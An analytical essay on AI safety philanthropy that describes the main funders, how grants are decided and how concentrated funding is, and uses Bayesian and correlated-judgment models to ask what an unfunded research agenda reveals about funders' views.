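# Why an AI safety agenda goes unfunded: telling funders' judgment from the effects of having few funders

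## Who funds AI safety and how a grant is decided

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. AI companies and governments fund some of this work, and philanthropists fund much of the rest. Most of the philanthropic money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who give with the help of one adviser, Coefficient Giving. The field contains many agendas, which are lines of research or advocacy with a shared aim and method. One example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network.

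An AI safety agenda may go several years without a large grant for two reasons, and both can be true of the same agenda. One is deliberate deprioritization, in which funders examined the agenda and left it unfunded because they judged it to be of low value. The other is structural neglect, in which the agenda lacks money that it would probably have if the same total were spread across more funders, more independent of one another and with enough staff. An outsider can infer less from a missing grant in a field with two funders than in a field with fifty, so this section begins with who the funders are and what they do before approving a grant.

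### The funders

The fullest public list of AI safety funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is itself a small funder, and many of the bulletin's numbers are best guesses based on public statements. The figures below are from the 1 November 2026 edition.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser and grantmaker, mainly for Tuna and Moskovitz | $409M | $1B | No |
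| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, also active in animal welfare | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools money from over a dozen donors | No figure | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Runs grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | Yes |
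| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | About $15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | No |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small, fast grants | Almost nothing | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund of the investor Jan Beckers | No figure | About $10M | Yes |
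| Manifund | Platform for public proposals | $6M | $8M | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Yes |

The 2025 column covers money that funders have already given. The 2026 column mixes announced budgets, one finished grant round and several extrapolations, and parts of it are uncertain. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reaches its figure of about $350 million by doubling half a year's growth in a running total on Longview's website. The November figure of $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

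Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder in both columns. It has funded AI safety since 2015, for most of that time under the name Open Philanthropy, which it dropped in November 2025. Its own totals cover a slightly different set of grants. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking put its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected for 2026.

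### The adviser and the donor

Coefficient Giving investigates and recommends grants, but the money usually belongs to someone else. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the staff who investigate grants work for a company that makes no grants. The grants come from other entities, including a public charity and a social welfare organisation that are Coefficient's own, and the Good Ventures Foundation, through which Tuna and Moskovitz give. These two donors also help govern the company that employs the grant investigators. Tuna chairs its board, and Moskovitz sits on it with Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, and Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

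Good Ventures is by far the largest of Coefficient's donors. Berger reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

Good Ventures, the donor, can turn down grants that its adviser, Coefficient Giving, favors. Coefficient wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures opts not to pursue, and gave conservative groups working on AI policy as a possible example. Good Ventures has also withdrawn from some areas altogether. An outsider who sees that a project got no grant can't tell whether Coefficient's staff or Good Ventures refused it, and only a refusal by the staff shows what the specialists thought of the work.

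### Answering applications and seeking out founders

A grantmaker finds, investigates and recommends grants. Most people probably picture the part of the job that involves reviewing proposals. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team, calls this passive grantmaking in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). An applicant sends a proposal, and the grantmaker investigates, often asks for changes to the plan or budget, and writes a recommendation for senior colleagues.

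In active grantmaking, the grantmaker decides that some problem needs an organisation, writes up the idea, and then looks for a founder or persuades an existing grantee to take it on. Hazell did this when he suggested to a research institute that it start a fellowship in practical policy skills. Coefficient Giving has been moving towards active grantmaking, and Hazell reports that it paused an open call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for this work. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people willing to found ambitious AI safety organisations.

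Six of the thirteen funders in the table take general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 percent of the total. That share somewhat understates the opportunities to apply, because Coefficient has open calls for training programmes and events, and its capacity-building team accepts general applications. Still, most of the money comes from funders that largely choose whom to approach.

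*Grantmaking for AI safety* describes how grantmakers judge a proposal, though its publisher, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, has Coefficient as its main funder. The grantmaker asks whether the project would do much good if it succeeded, and whether the applicants are likely to make it succeed. Applicants have reason to flatter their own plans, so the grantmaker also talks to their former colleagues and to neutral experts. Grantmakers in AI safety use numerical estimates of cost-effectiveness less than grantmakers in other areas of philanthropy do, and rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants.

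Then somebody has to approve the grant. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from just one person besides the lead investigator. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman, for an institute that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. In a low-confidence estimate from March 2026, Hazell put the number of people doing this kind of grantmaking at the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time positions worldwide. An agenda that none of these people knows well may struggle to get funded even if none of them thinks badly of it.

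### The funding bar

Funders often explain a refusal by saying that a proposal fell below their funding bar, which is the lowest expected value per dollar at which they will still make a grant. Expected value is the good a grant might do, weighted by how likely it is to do it. An adviser with $100 million to spend and $150 million worth of proposals would rank them by expected value per dollar and fund them from the top down until the money ran out. The last grant made would mark the bar. A bigger budget would lower the bar, and better proposals would raise it.

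Coefficient has many funds, and AI safety competes with causes such as global health and farm animal welfare. Berger writes in his letter that an extra dollar should do roughly as much good in any one fund as in any other, and that if it doesn't, money should move to the fund where it does more. He also likes that, with a bar in place, a funder doesn't need to share a grantee's strategy and should pay for any opportunity that clears the bar.

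In global health, Coefficient expects a grant to do at least 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving that dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. 80,000 Hours points out that Coefficient does not use this multiplier for AI safety, but reasons that it wouldn't make AI safety grants if it thought they were much less valuable. That seems a fair inference about the grants Coefficient makes. It doesn't help much with the proposals Coefficient rejects, because outsiders have no published number to check a rejection against.

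The bar also moves over time. Good Ventures is speeding up its giving, as *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) describes for global health, and most of Coefficient Giving's other funds also have larger budgets in 2026. Other things equal, a proposal that fell just short in 2022 might clear the bar now. Besides value per dollar, staff time is a constraint. Coefficient Giving names it as the main limit on its growth and expects to keep turning down many good proposals in favour of its most important bets.

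### Measuring concentration

A count of funders tells us little about concentration, the degree to which a few decision-makers control or advise a field's money. Manifund's grants database lists more than 800 funders, most of them tiny next to Coefficient. Economists who study concentrated markets use the Herfindahl index, which gives large players more weight. Take each funder's share of the total, square it, and add up the squares:

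*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

With a single funder the index is 1. With four equal funders it is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

The funders in the table gave about $566 million in 2025. Coefficient gave 72 percent of that, which contributes about 0.52 (0.72 squared) to the index. All the other funders together add only 0.02, so the index is 0.54, equivalent to 1.9 equal funders. The summer edition's figures give the same result. For 2026, the index is 0.33, or 3.0 equal funders, based on the November expectations, and 0.38, or 2.6 equal funders, based on the summer ones.

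The field looks less concentrated in 2026, but much of the change depends on one newcomer, the OpenAI Foundation, which had published no list of its AI safety grants by 1 November. Without its expected $250 million, the concentration index for 2026 is 0.42, equivalent to 2.4 funders of equal size.

The inputs have other problems:

- Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 adds together two funds. One is for AI. The other, worth $85 million, also pays for work on other global catastrophic risks and for the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do good as cost-effectively as possible.
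- Some grants are missing from Coefficient's public database, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation and its largest AI safety grant ever. Manifund does not know what the unpublished grants of 2025 add up to.
- Astralis has no figure for 2025, although it raised and spent over $30 million in its first 18 months.
- Some money appears twice. Moskovitz, for instance, pays for $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and has pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

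None of this changes the index much. If we count only the $351 million that Coefficient itself reports for 2025, and $20 million for Astralis, the index falls to 0.46, equivalent to 2.2 equal funders. Counting Moskovitz's contributions as Coefficient's raises the 2026 index from 0.33 to 0.35.

A more serious difficulty is that the index counts every funder as a separate judge. By October 2025 Coefficient was advising over 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. If such a donor follows its advice, a table may list an extra funder who adds no independent judgment. If ten of them each gave $5 million in 2025 on top of the sums in the table, counting them separately would lower the index from 0.54 to 0.46 and make the field look more diverse. Counting their $50 million with Coefficient's money would raise it to 0.57. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, because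 Coefficient's figure for money from other donors covers all causes and donors don't always follow advice. But as a measure of how many independent opinions an agenda could have had, shares of money probably understate concentration.

Funders can also share a source of wealth. Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on AI, in which case an AI crash would shrink both budgets at once.

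Some facts suggest that judgment is less concentrated than the money. Coefficient has 43 grant staff on AI-focused teams, and they may disagree with one another. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that from the early days Coefficient funded many grantees who disagreed about the risks and the remedies, and that it considered this a strength. SFF relies on part-time evaluators for its recommendations (twelve in 2026) and gives around 40 other people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for faster grants. So when Moskovitz gives through SFF, the money is still his but different people assess the proposals. Coefficient has acknowledged that it and Good Ventures hold a concentrated share of the field's funding, and has said that other funders could correct its blind spots.

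### Whether anyone could replace the main funder

Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory service for major donors, proposes a different measure, which is whether any other funder could supply most of a grantee's budget if its main funder withdrew. Lewars believes that for many of Coefficient's grantees, no other funder could. He offers no count, and he acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he advises donors and manages a fund of his own. But his test, unlike the Herfindahl index, takes account of how much money a particular organisation needs.

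Kairos, which builds programmes to bring talented people into AI safety, has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. Replacing that $25 million a year would have taken over 40 percent of Longview's AI safety giving in 2025, or about 70 percent of SFF's. It looks easier in 2026, when four other funders each plan to give $100 million or more. But Kairos would still need a quarter of the annual budget of Macroscopic or Astralis, and none of the four takes general applications.

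An organisation that lists several supporters may still get most of its money from one. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research organisation FAR.AI named five principal supporters for its 2025 funding. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies records from Coefficient's grants database, lists a three-year, $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI dated September 2025. If that grant is part of the package, as seems likely, Coefficient supplied most of the money. FAR.AI would still be easier to rescue than Kairos, because two or three other funders could have afforded $9.6 million a year in 2025.

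If an agenda never had a main funder, the number of funders it could turn to depends on how much money it needs. A researcher who needs $100,000 can now apply to any of six funders that accept general applications, and if none of them funds the work, that is some evidence of how funders judge it. A project that needed $20 million a year had far fewer possible funders in 2025. It would have used up a third of Longview's AI safety giving or more than half of SFF's, so whether it was funded depended very largely on Coefficient and Good Ventures.

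## The points at which an agenda can fail to get money

Funders pay for projects, so an agenda gets money only through the projects that people propose within it. Someone has to think of a project and either apply or be noticed by a grantmaker. A grantmaker then has to read the proposal and investigate it, the adviser has to recommend it, and the donor has to approve it. A project can stop at any of these steps. Depending on the step, either someone who knows the subject has judged the work and turned it down, or nobody has looked at it.

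### From an idea to a grant

A project that nobody conceives leaves no trace, and from outside it looks the same as one that every funder turned down.

Once someone has thought of a project, it has to reach a funder. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, staff identify most grantees themselves and only occasionally run open calls.

The rules of an open call can also put an agenda at a disadvantage. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, typically favoured first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and asked smaller projects to try other funders first. It preferred researchers at established institutions to independent ones, and discouraged new organisations with broad aims. Such rules save staff time and may well pick out stronger projects, but they don't measure the value of an agenda. A young agenda with a few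 independent researchers would have fitted them badly, however good its ideas. Nobody knows how many people read the rules and decided not to apply.

Applicants to that call began with a short form that was meant to take an hour at most. Coefficient planned to answer everyone, most of them within a week, but usually without feedback, so applicants rejected at this step might not learn why. Another funder, Macroscopic, accepts proposals by email but, according to Manifund, doesn't respond to most of them.

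A quick refusal may still be a judgment of merit. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for whatever information would let him say no fastest, so that he can concentrate on the strongest proposals. But a grantmaker might refuse a proposal because of a weak budget or an inexperienced founder, and either is little evidence about the agenda itself.

Other refusals result from a lack of staff. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject proposals that were plausibly above its bar, or leave them in the queue too long, mostly because it had too few grantmakers to evaluate them. He wrote this in March 2026 to persuade people to become grantmakers, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage, but he was also describing a failing of his own former team. Some of these proposals would presumably have fallen below the bar on a closer look. An applicant who got no feedback couldn't tell whether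 a proposal had been refused for lack of staff or on its merits.

Hazell roughly estimates that there are 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide, or 70 to 90 counting programme leaders and people in advisory roles. Coefficient's AI-focused teams alone have 43 grant staff, so the narrower count for late 2026 is probably close to 60 or higher. The 13 funders tabulated earlier expect to give about $1.85 billion this year, so even 60 grantmakers would have to direct about $31 million each.

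If senior staff agree that a project is worth a closer look, Coefficient's investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex grants take four to six months. A refusal at this point is much better evidence of a considered judgment, though the judgment may be about the team or the plan rather than the agenda. Delay can also end a project. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major lab and had other offers. Coefficient funded their new organisation, but the grant probably wouldn't have happened if it had moved more slowly.

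The investigator then writes up the case for a manager and senior leaders, who often decide within a week or two. Hazell warns that a project can look obviously good to a specialist but not to the person who approves it, so the grantmaker has to argue for it. An agenda with no advocate on the staff is at a disadvantage here. Refusals at this step are judgments of merit, but outsiders rarely see them because Coefficient's public database lists only the grants it made.

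The donor's decision comes last. Across all its causes, over 99.5 percent of the grants that Coefficient conditionally approved went on to receive money, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. But Good Ventures does pass up some opportunities that Coefficient finds outstanding, so most of these refusals probably happen earlier, when staff don't bring forward what they know the donor won't fund. Hazell writes that funders sometimes have firm preferences against work that a grantmaker would support. This wasn't a huge problem for him, but he knows others for whom it was much bigger.

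A donor may have good reasons for refusing a grant, but the refusal probably doesn't rest on a second expert review. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that she and Moskovitz helped create what became Coefficient instead of hiring foundation staff at Good Ventures.

Late refusals are easier to see when a funder publishes its recommendations first. In October 2026 SFF publicly withdrew a recommended grant to a researcher because of statements it found objectionable. The researcher's name has since disappeared from SFF's list, so someone who reads only the list would not know about the recommendation.

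Few funders publish how many projects get through each step. One exception is grantmaking.ai, a small programme housed under Manifund. Its first round received 581 applications. The programme screened out 143, its reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects received money, which used up the round's $1 million. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing from the round.

### How a well-regarded group can lack money

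In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, appealed for applicants to its AI teams in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026). He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use, among them METR, which tests what AI models can do, and MATS, which trains safety researchers. SFF's temporary evaluators, who have sometimes included Alexander, take a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups like these because the groups seem good and underfunded. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. He couldn't see how SFF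 could be doing good while Coefficient was urgently looking for grantmakers and these groups still had room for more money.

Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss the five groups, but he gave four reasons why a group can have a funding gap even when Coefficient thinks it is performing well:

- The group wants a wider range of donors, and money from other donors is scarcer than Coefficient's.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough per dollar to clear Coefficient's bar.
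- Its need is recent, and Coefficient can't afford to check every grantee's needs every few months.
- It is in Coefficient's queue, and no one will have time to investigate it soon.

Only the bar is a judgment of merit, and it applies to the next dollar rather than to the group as a whole. Needs go unchecked and the queue forms because there are too few staff. Other donors are scarce because funding is concentrated. A group that wanted a second donor would find one more easily in a field with ten funders of similar size.

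Muehlhauser didn't say how often each reason applies. All four also apply only to groups that Coefficient already knows and likes. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year. The reasons therefore better explain why a known grantee stays smaller than it could be than why an agenda gets no money.

Muehlhauser guessed that many SFF grantees were groups that Coefficient was happy to fund but that had funding gaps for one of these four reasons. For some others, he knew something specific that made him doubt the grant, and he wondered whether people with more time and context would have made it. So a group that looks neglected to one funder may have a weakness that another funder knows about but can't publish.

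Some commenters doubted that the number of grantmakers was the limit. Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, estimated that there were about 28 people working in AI safety for every grantmaker, which he thought was manageable. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the better comparison was with the number of people who could work in the field if someone funded them. Aaron Scher thought that Coefficient had plenty of money but too few strong applicants. In that case, more grantmakers would help only if they could create good projects themselves, and Scher had not seen enough evidence to be confident that they could.

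The shortage is also partly Coefficient's own choice. It often hires fewer people in a round than it planned, because too few applicants clear its bar and managers have limited time. These roles received over 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email that one commenter posted. A funder that hired more freely, or investigated less deeply, would review more proposals and probably make more mistakes. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Coefficient has the balance right. Either way, when an agenda goes unfunded because of a hiring policy, nobody has judged it to be of low value.

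### Areas that Good Ventures left out

Muehlhauser's four reasons concern individual groups. Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (December 2024) lists whole areas that Good Ventures, advised by what was then Open Philanthropy, had stopped funding or was not fully funding. Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, had just evaluated applications for SFF. The categories are his own, and the table sorts them and Muehlhauser's four reasons by what seems to have kept the money away.

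| What kept the money away | Muehlhauser's reasons, May 2026 | Todd's list, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser's judgment of value | Below the bar | Most agent foundations work; nuclear security |
| The donor's withdrawal | None | Many Republican-leaning think tanks; digital sentience and other "post-alignment" causes; the rationality community; high school outreach |
| Too few staff | Recent need not checked; waiting in the queue | Technical safety nonprofits (in part); small, new or urgent projects |
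| The grantee's wish for other donors | Wants a wider range of donors | Many think tanks outside the US that don't want to appear under American influence |
| Legal limits | None | Political campaigns, to which foundations can't contribute |

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. The rationality community grew up around the forum LessWrong and includes MIRI, one of the oldest AI safety research organisations.

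The row for the donor's withdrawal is the least certain. Todd reports that the funding stopped but gives no reasons, so a judgment of merit could explain some of these entries. For the conservative think tanks, Coefficient has said that Good Ventures might decline such groups, which suggests that the donor was the reason. The donor may have stopped funding work on digital sentience (the question of whether AI systems could have experiences) because he doubted its value, feared for his reputation, or both.

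Todd suspected that Open Philanthropy was underfunding technical safety partly because it had struggled to hire, though hiring had begun to get easier by the time he wrote. He also thought an adviser of its size could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000. By his rough guess, organisations in the areas on his list had access to only a quarter of the available philanthropic money, so they had to meet a higher standard for funding.

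Todd names nine areas, not counting the small and urgent projects he discusses separately. Only two of them clearly lacked money because the adviser thought the work less valuable. We can't infer that seven ninths of unfunded work is neglected, because Todd was looking for openings for other donors and had little reason to list ideas that everyone had rejected.

### Proposals that nobody writes

An agenda may also go unfunded because no one has proposed a promising project to fund. In late 2025 the head of Coefficient's AI governance team wrote, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders didn't receive promising applications. The gaps included technology to verify international AI treaties and policy work in many important countries. Coefficient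 wanted to fund this work, so its absence doesn't show that Coefficient thought it worthless. In his letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger writes that for many of its best grants Coefficient first had to recruit a founder or, in effect, incubate an organisation.

The word "promising" leaves some room for doubt, because an activity would still count as a gap if Coefficient received an application for it and found the application weak, even if another funder would have liked it.

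Proposals may be missing because few people have the necessary skills or want to start an organisation, but concentrated funding can make the problem worse. A researcher who expects one funder to decide has good reason to plan work that funder will like and drop ideas it probably won't. In its AI governance call, Coefficient told applicants that familiarity with its perspective "will likely improve" their odds, but also that it expected many strong applicants to disagree significantly with most of its staff.

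Grantmakers also shape proposals directly. Jake Mendel of Coefficient's technical safety team, whom Hazell quotes, spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, for example by writing calls that describe the research he wants to fund and by steering applicants towards better-targeted plans. This probably improves many proposals, but it also draws the field's plans closer to the views of a small staff. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Berger warns against a funder thinking it has all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors.

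An agenda may also lack a grantmaker who would think to ask for proposals. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, TsviBT claimed to be qualified to make grants for human intelligence amplification, which aims to make people smarter. TsviBT wrote that many leaders in AI safety see this work as a crucial second or third priority. TsviBT had messaged a couple of people to find out whether it was worth applying to Coefficient, and had not heard back.

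These incentives and anecdotes don't show how many proposals the concentration of funding has suppressed, though new money does seem to bring some out. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people, drew more than 100 applicants for its first round, according to Manifund. It gave $132,000 to eight of them. We can't tell from the small number of awards how many of the proposals were good.

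### When structural neglect and a negative judgment coexist

Calling an agenda structurally neglected means claiming that it would probably have more money if more independent funders, each with enough staff, were distributing the same total and the same people were available to do the work. The total has to stay the same because almost any agenda would get more money if the total were larger.

A simple model shows what the extra funders change. Suppose that each of *n* funders would support an agenda with probability *p*, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them supports it is

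1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.3, the agenda has a 30 percent chance of getting some money with one funder and an 83 percent chance with five who decide independently. If each of the five holds a fifth of the money and would give the agenda the same share of its budget as the single funder would, the expected total is the same, but the agenda is much less likely to get nothing. Correlated judgments weaken this effect, and if all five funders always agreed, the chance of getting some money would fall back to 30 percent.

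Having more funders also makes bad projects more likely to get money. If five funders decide independently and each has a 5 percent chance of supporting an agenda, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will. Some AI safety projects could do harm, and with more funders it is more likely that one will overrate such a project and fund it. This is a version of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Lewars, who wants more large funders, accepts it as a serious objection. An agenda that goes unfunded because there are few funders therefore doesn't necessarily deserve the money.

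An agenda can go unfunded even when the main funder has studied it carefully. That funder may sincerely conclude that the agenda has little value, while several other funders, had they existed, would have disagreed and paid for it.

| | More independent funders would probably support it | More independent funders would probably not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **The main funder judged it to be of low value** | Deliberate deprioritization and structural neglect together: a sincere no on a question that divides experts | Deliberate deprioritization alone: a sincere no that most informed funders would share |
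| **The main funder made no such judgment** | Structural neglect alone: good work stuck in a queue, or ruled out by one donor's preferences | Neither: no one able to do the work, or a law that keeps foundations out |

Missing proposals can belong in either column of the bottom row. Researchers who dropped their plans because they expected one funder to dislike them would probably revive those plans with more funders around. If nobody has the skills to do the work, more funders won't help much, at least at first.

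By Todd's account, most agent foundations work belongs in the top row, because Open Philanthropy had decided that it fell below the bar. Even a complete and honest explanation from Open Philanthropy couldn't establish which column the work belongs in, because that depends on what funders with other views and their own staff would have done.

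## What the absence of a grant is evidence of

Funders turn down poor work more often than good work, so an outsider who learns that an agenda has no grant should usually think somewhat less of it. How much less depends on whether any funder looked at the agenda and how good that funder's judgment is. If several funders rejected it, whether they decided independently also matters. We can roughly estimate the size of the change with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

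### One refusal

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and real ones for AI safety don't seem to exist. An agenda counts as good here if it would clear the funding bar of a funder who knew everything relevant about it. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking an agenda has a 30 percent chance of being good, and that a funder who examines agendas declines 40 percent of the good ones and 90 percent of the poor ones.

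Out of 1,000 such agendas, 300 are good, and the funder declines 120 of them. It also declines 630 of the 700 poor ones. So 120 of the 750 refused agendas are good, which is 16 percent:

P(good | refused) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.16

One refusal after an examination therefore cuts the chance roughly in half. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two refusal rates, 0.4 to 0.9, or 0.44. Someone who started at 60 percent would end at 40 percent, so two outsiders can accept the same refusal as evidence and still disagree about the agenda.

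A donor who has left an area and declines everything in it refuses good and poor work at the same rate. The ratio is then 1, and the refusal leaves the 30 percent unchanged. The refusal provides some evidence only if the donor left because the work looked poor.

### No grant and no known refusal

Usually an outsider sees only that there is no grant, and few funders publish how much they examine. Suppose the funder examines only a quarter of all agendas and picks them without regard to merit. A good agenda then goes without a grant 85 percent of the time, 75 percent because the funder never examined it and 10 percent because the funder examined it and declined. For a poor agenda the figure is 97.5 percent. Because these two rates are so close, the absence of a grant lowers the probability that the agenda is good only from 30 percent to about 27 percent.

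The lack of a grant is stronger evidence against an agenda if grantmakers are good at choosing which agendas to examine. If the funder examined half of the good agendas and 15 percent of the poor ones, which is still about a quarter of the total, the lack of a grant would lower the chance that an agenda is good to 23 percent. People who argue that Coefficient Giving would surely have noticed a good agenda are assuming this kind of screening. That seems reasonable for an agenda that the whole field has discussed for years, but much less so for one with three independent researchers.

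Each additional funder's silence adds only a little evidence. If five funders each examine a random quarter of agendas and decide independently, silence from all five lowers the chance to 18 percent. That is slightly weaker evidence than a single refusal from a funder who examined the agenda.

### Several refusals

Suppose five funders have all examined the agenda and declined it. If they decided independently, the ratio of 0.44 applies five times, and the chance that the agenda is good falls below 1 percent. If the five always decide alike, perhaps because they all follow the same adviser, the last four refusals add no evidence and the chance stays at 16 percent. An outsider who only counts refusals can't tell these cases apart.

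Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much several sources are worth when their errors tend to go in the same direction. If there are *n* equally accurate sources, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent sources is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

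A correlation of 0 means that knowing one source's error doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the errors always match. The formula comes from averaging. Errors specific to one source tend to cancel out as more sources are averaged, but an error they all share stays the same size.

With five funders and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 at this correlation, so even a hundred funders would count as fewer than two independent ones. The table gives other values.

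| Number of funders | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 13 | 13 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | None | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

AI safety funding in 2025 was about as concentrated as if it had come from 1.9 equal funders. Two equal funders whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would provide only as much evidence as 1.3 independent judges. Likewise, if a single grantmaker turns down ten projects within an agenda, and the errors in those decisions have a correlation of 0.8, the ten refusals provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

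Extra funders can still be useful when their judgments are correlated. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority is almost certain to be right if there are enough voters, they vote independently, and each is right more often than wrong. Ladha proved in 1992 that this result still holds for correlated votes if the average correlation is low enough.

### Where the formula is only an approximation

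Clemen and Winkler focused mainly on numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives the same ceiling of 1/ρ for experts who state probabilities. Funders mostly say yes or no, and for such decisions the correlation alone doesn't determine how much evidence a unanimous refusal provides.

If we treat the five refusals in the example as 1.7 independent ones, the chance that the agenda is good is about 10 percent. We can check this against two ways a correlation of 0.5 might arise. In one, all five funders share a single decision half the time and otherwise decide separately, which gives 11 percent. In the other, each funder follows an outside opinion leader some of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) shows that if the leader is as accurate as the followers, the correlation between two funders' decisions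 is the square of the chance that a funder follows the leader. A correlation of 0.5 then means that each funder follows the leader 71 percent of the time, and the chance that the agenda is good is 8 percent. The formula is close enough in both cases, given how rough the inputs are.

The formula also did well in a test on AI models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine models serving as judges made the same mistakes. The average correlation was 0.39, for which the formula predicts about 2.2 effective votes. The measured values stayed close to the formula's predictions as the panel grew from one model to nine.

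People are most likely to misjudge unanimous verdicts. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70 percent of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores behind their answers, all 14 were wrong about once in 66 cases. A shared mistake is therefore not rare, though a field in which every funder has said no may look as if it has settled the matter.

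### Funders who watch one another

Funders' decisions may also agree because later funders know what earlier ones decided. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that it can be rational to copy earlier decisions whatever one's own information suggests, which starts an informational cascade. Their opening example is a paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee who learns that one journal has rejected it leans towards rejection, and a referee who learns of two rejections leans further.

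In their basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is as likely to be worth having as not. Each person has a private clue, which is right with probability above one half, and sees the earlier decisions but not the clues behind them. The first person follows their clue. The second follows theirs if it agrees with the first person's decision, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the first two both reject, the third rejects too, even with a favourable clue, because two apparent negatives outweigh one positive. Everyone after that reasons the same way, so later rejections add no new information.

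When each clue is right 75 percent of the time, the line settles on the wrong answer about 19 percent of the time, no matter how many people are in it. If they pooled their clues instead, a few dozen people would almost always be right. In the example with five funders, if the last three merely copied the first two, the five refusals count as at most two independent refusals, and the chance that the agenda is good is at least 8 percent rather than under 1 percent.

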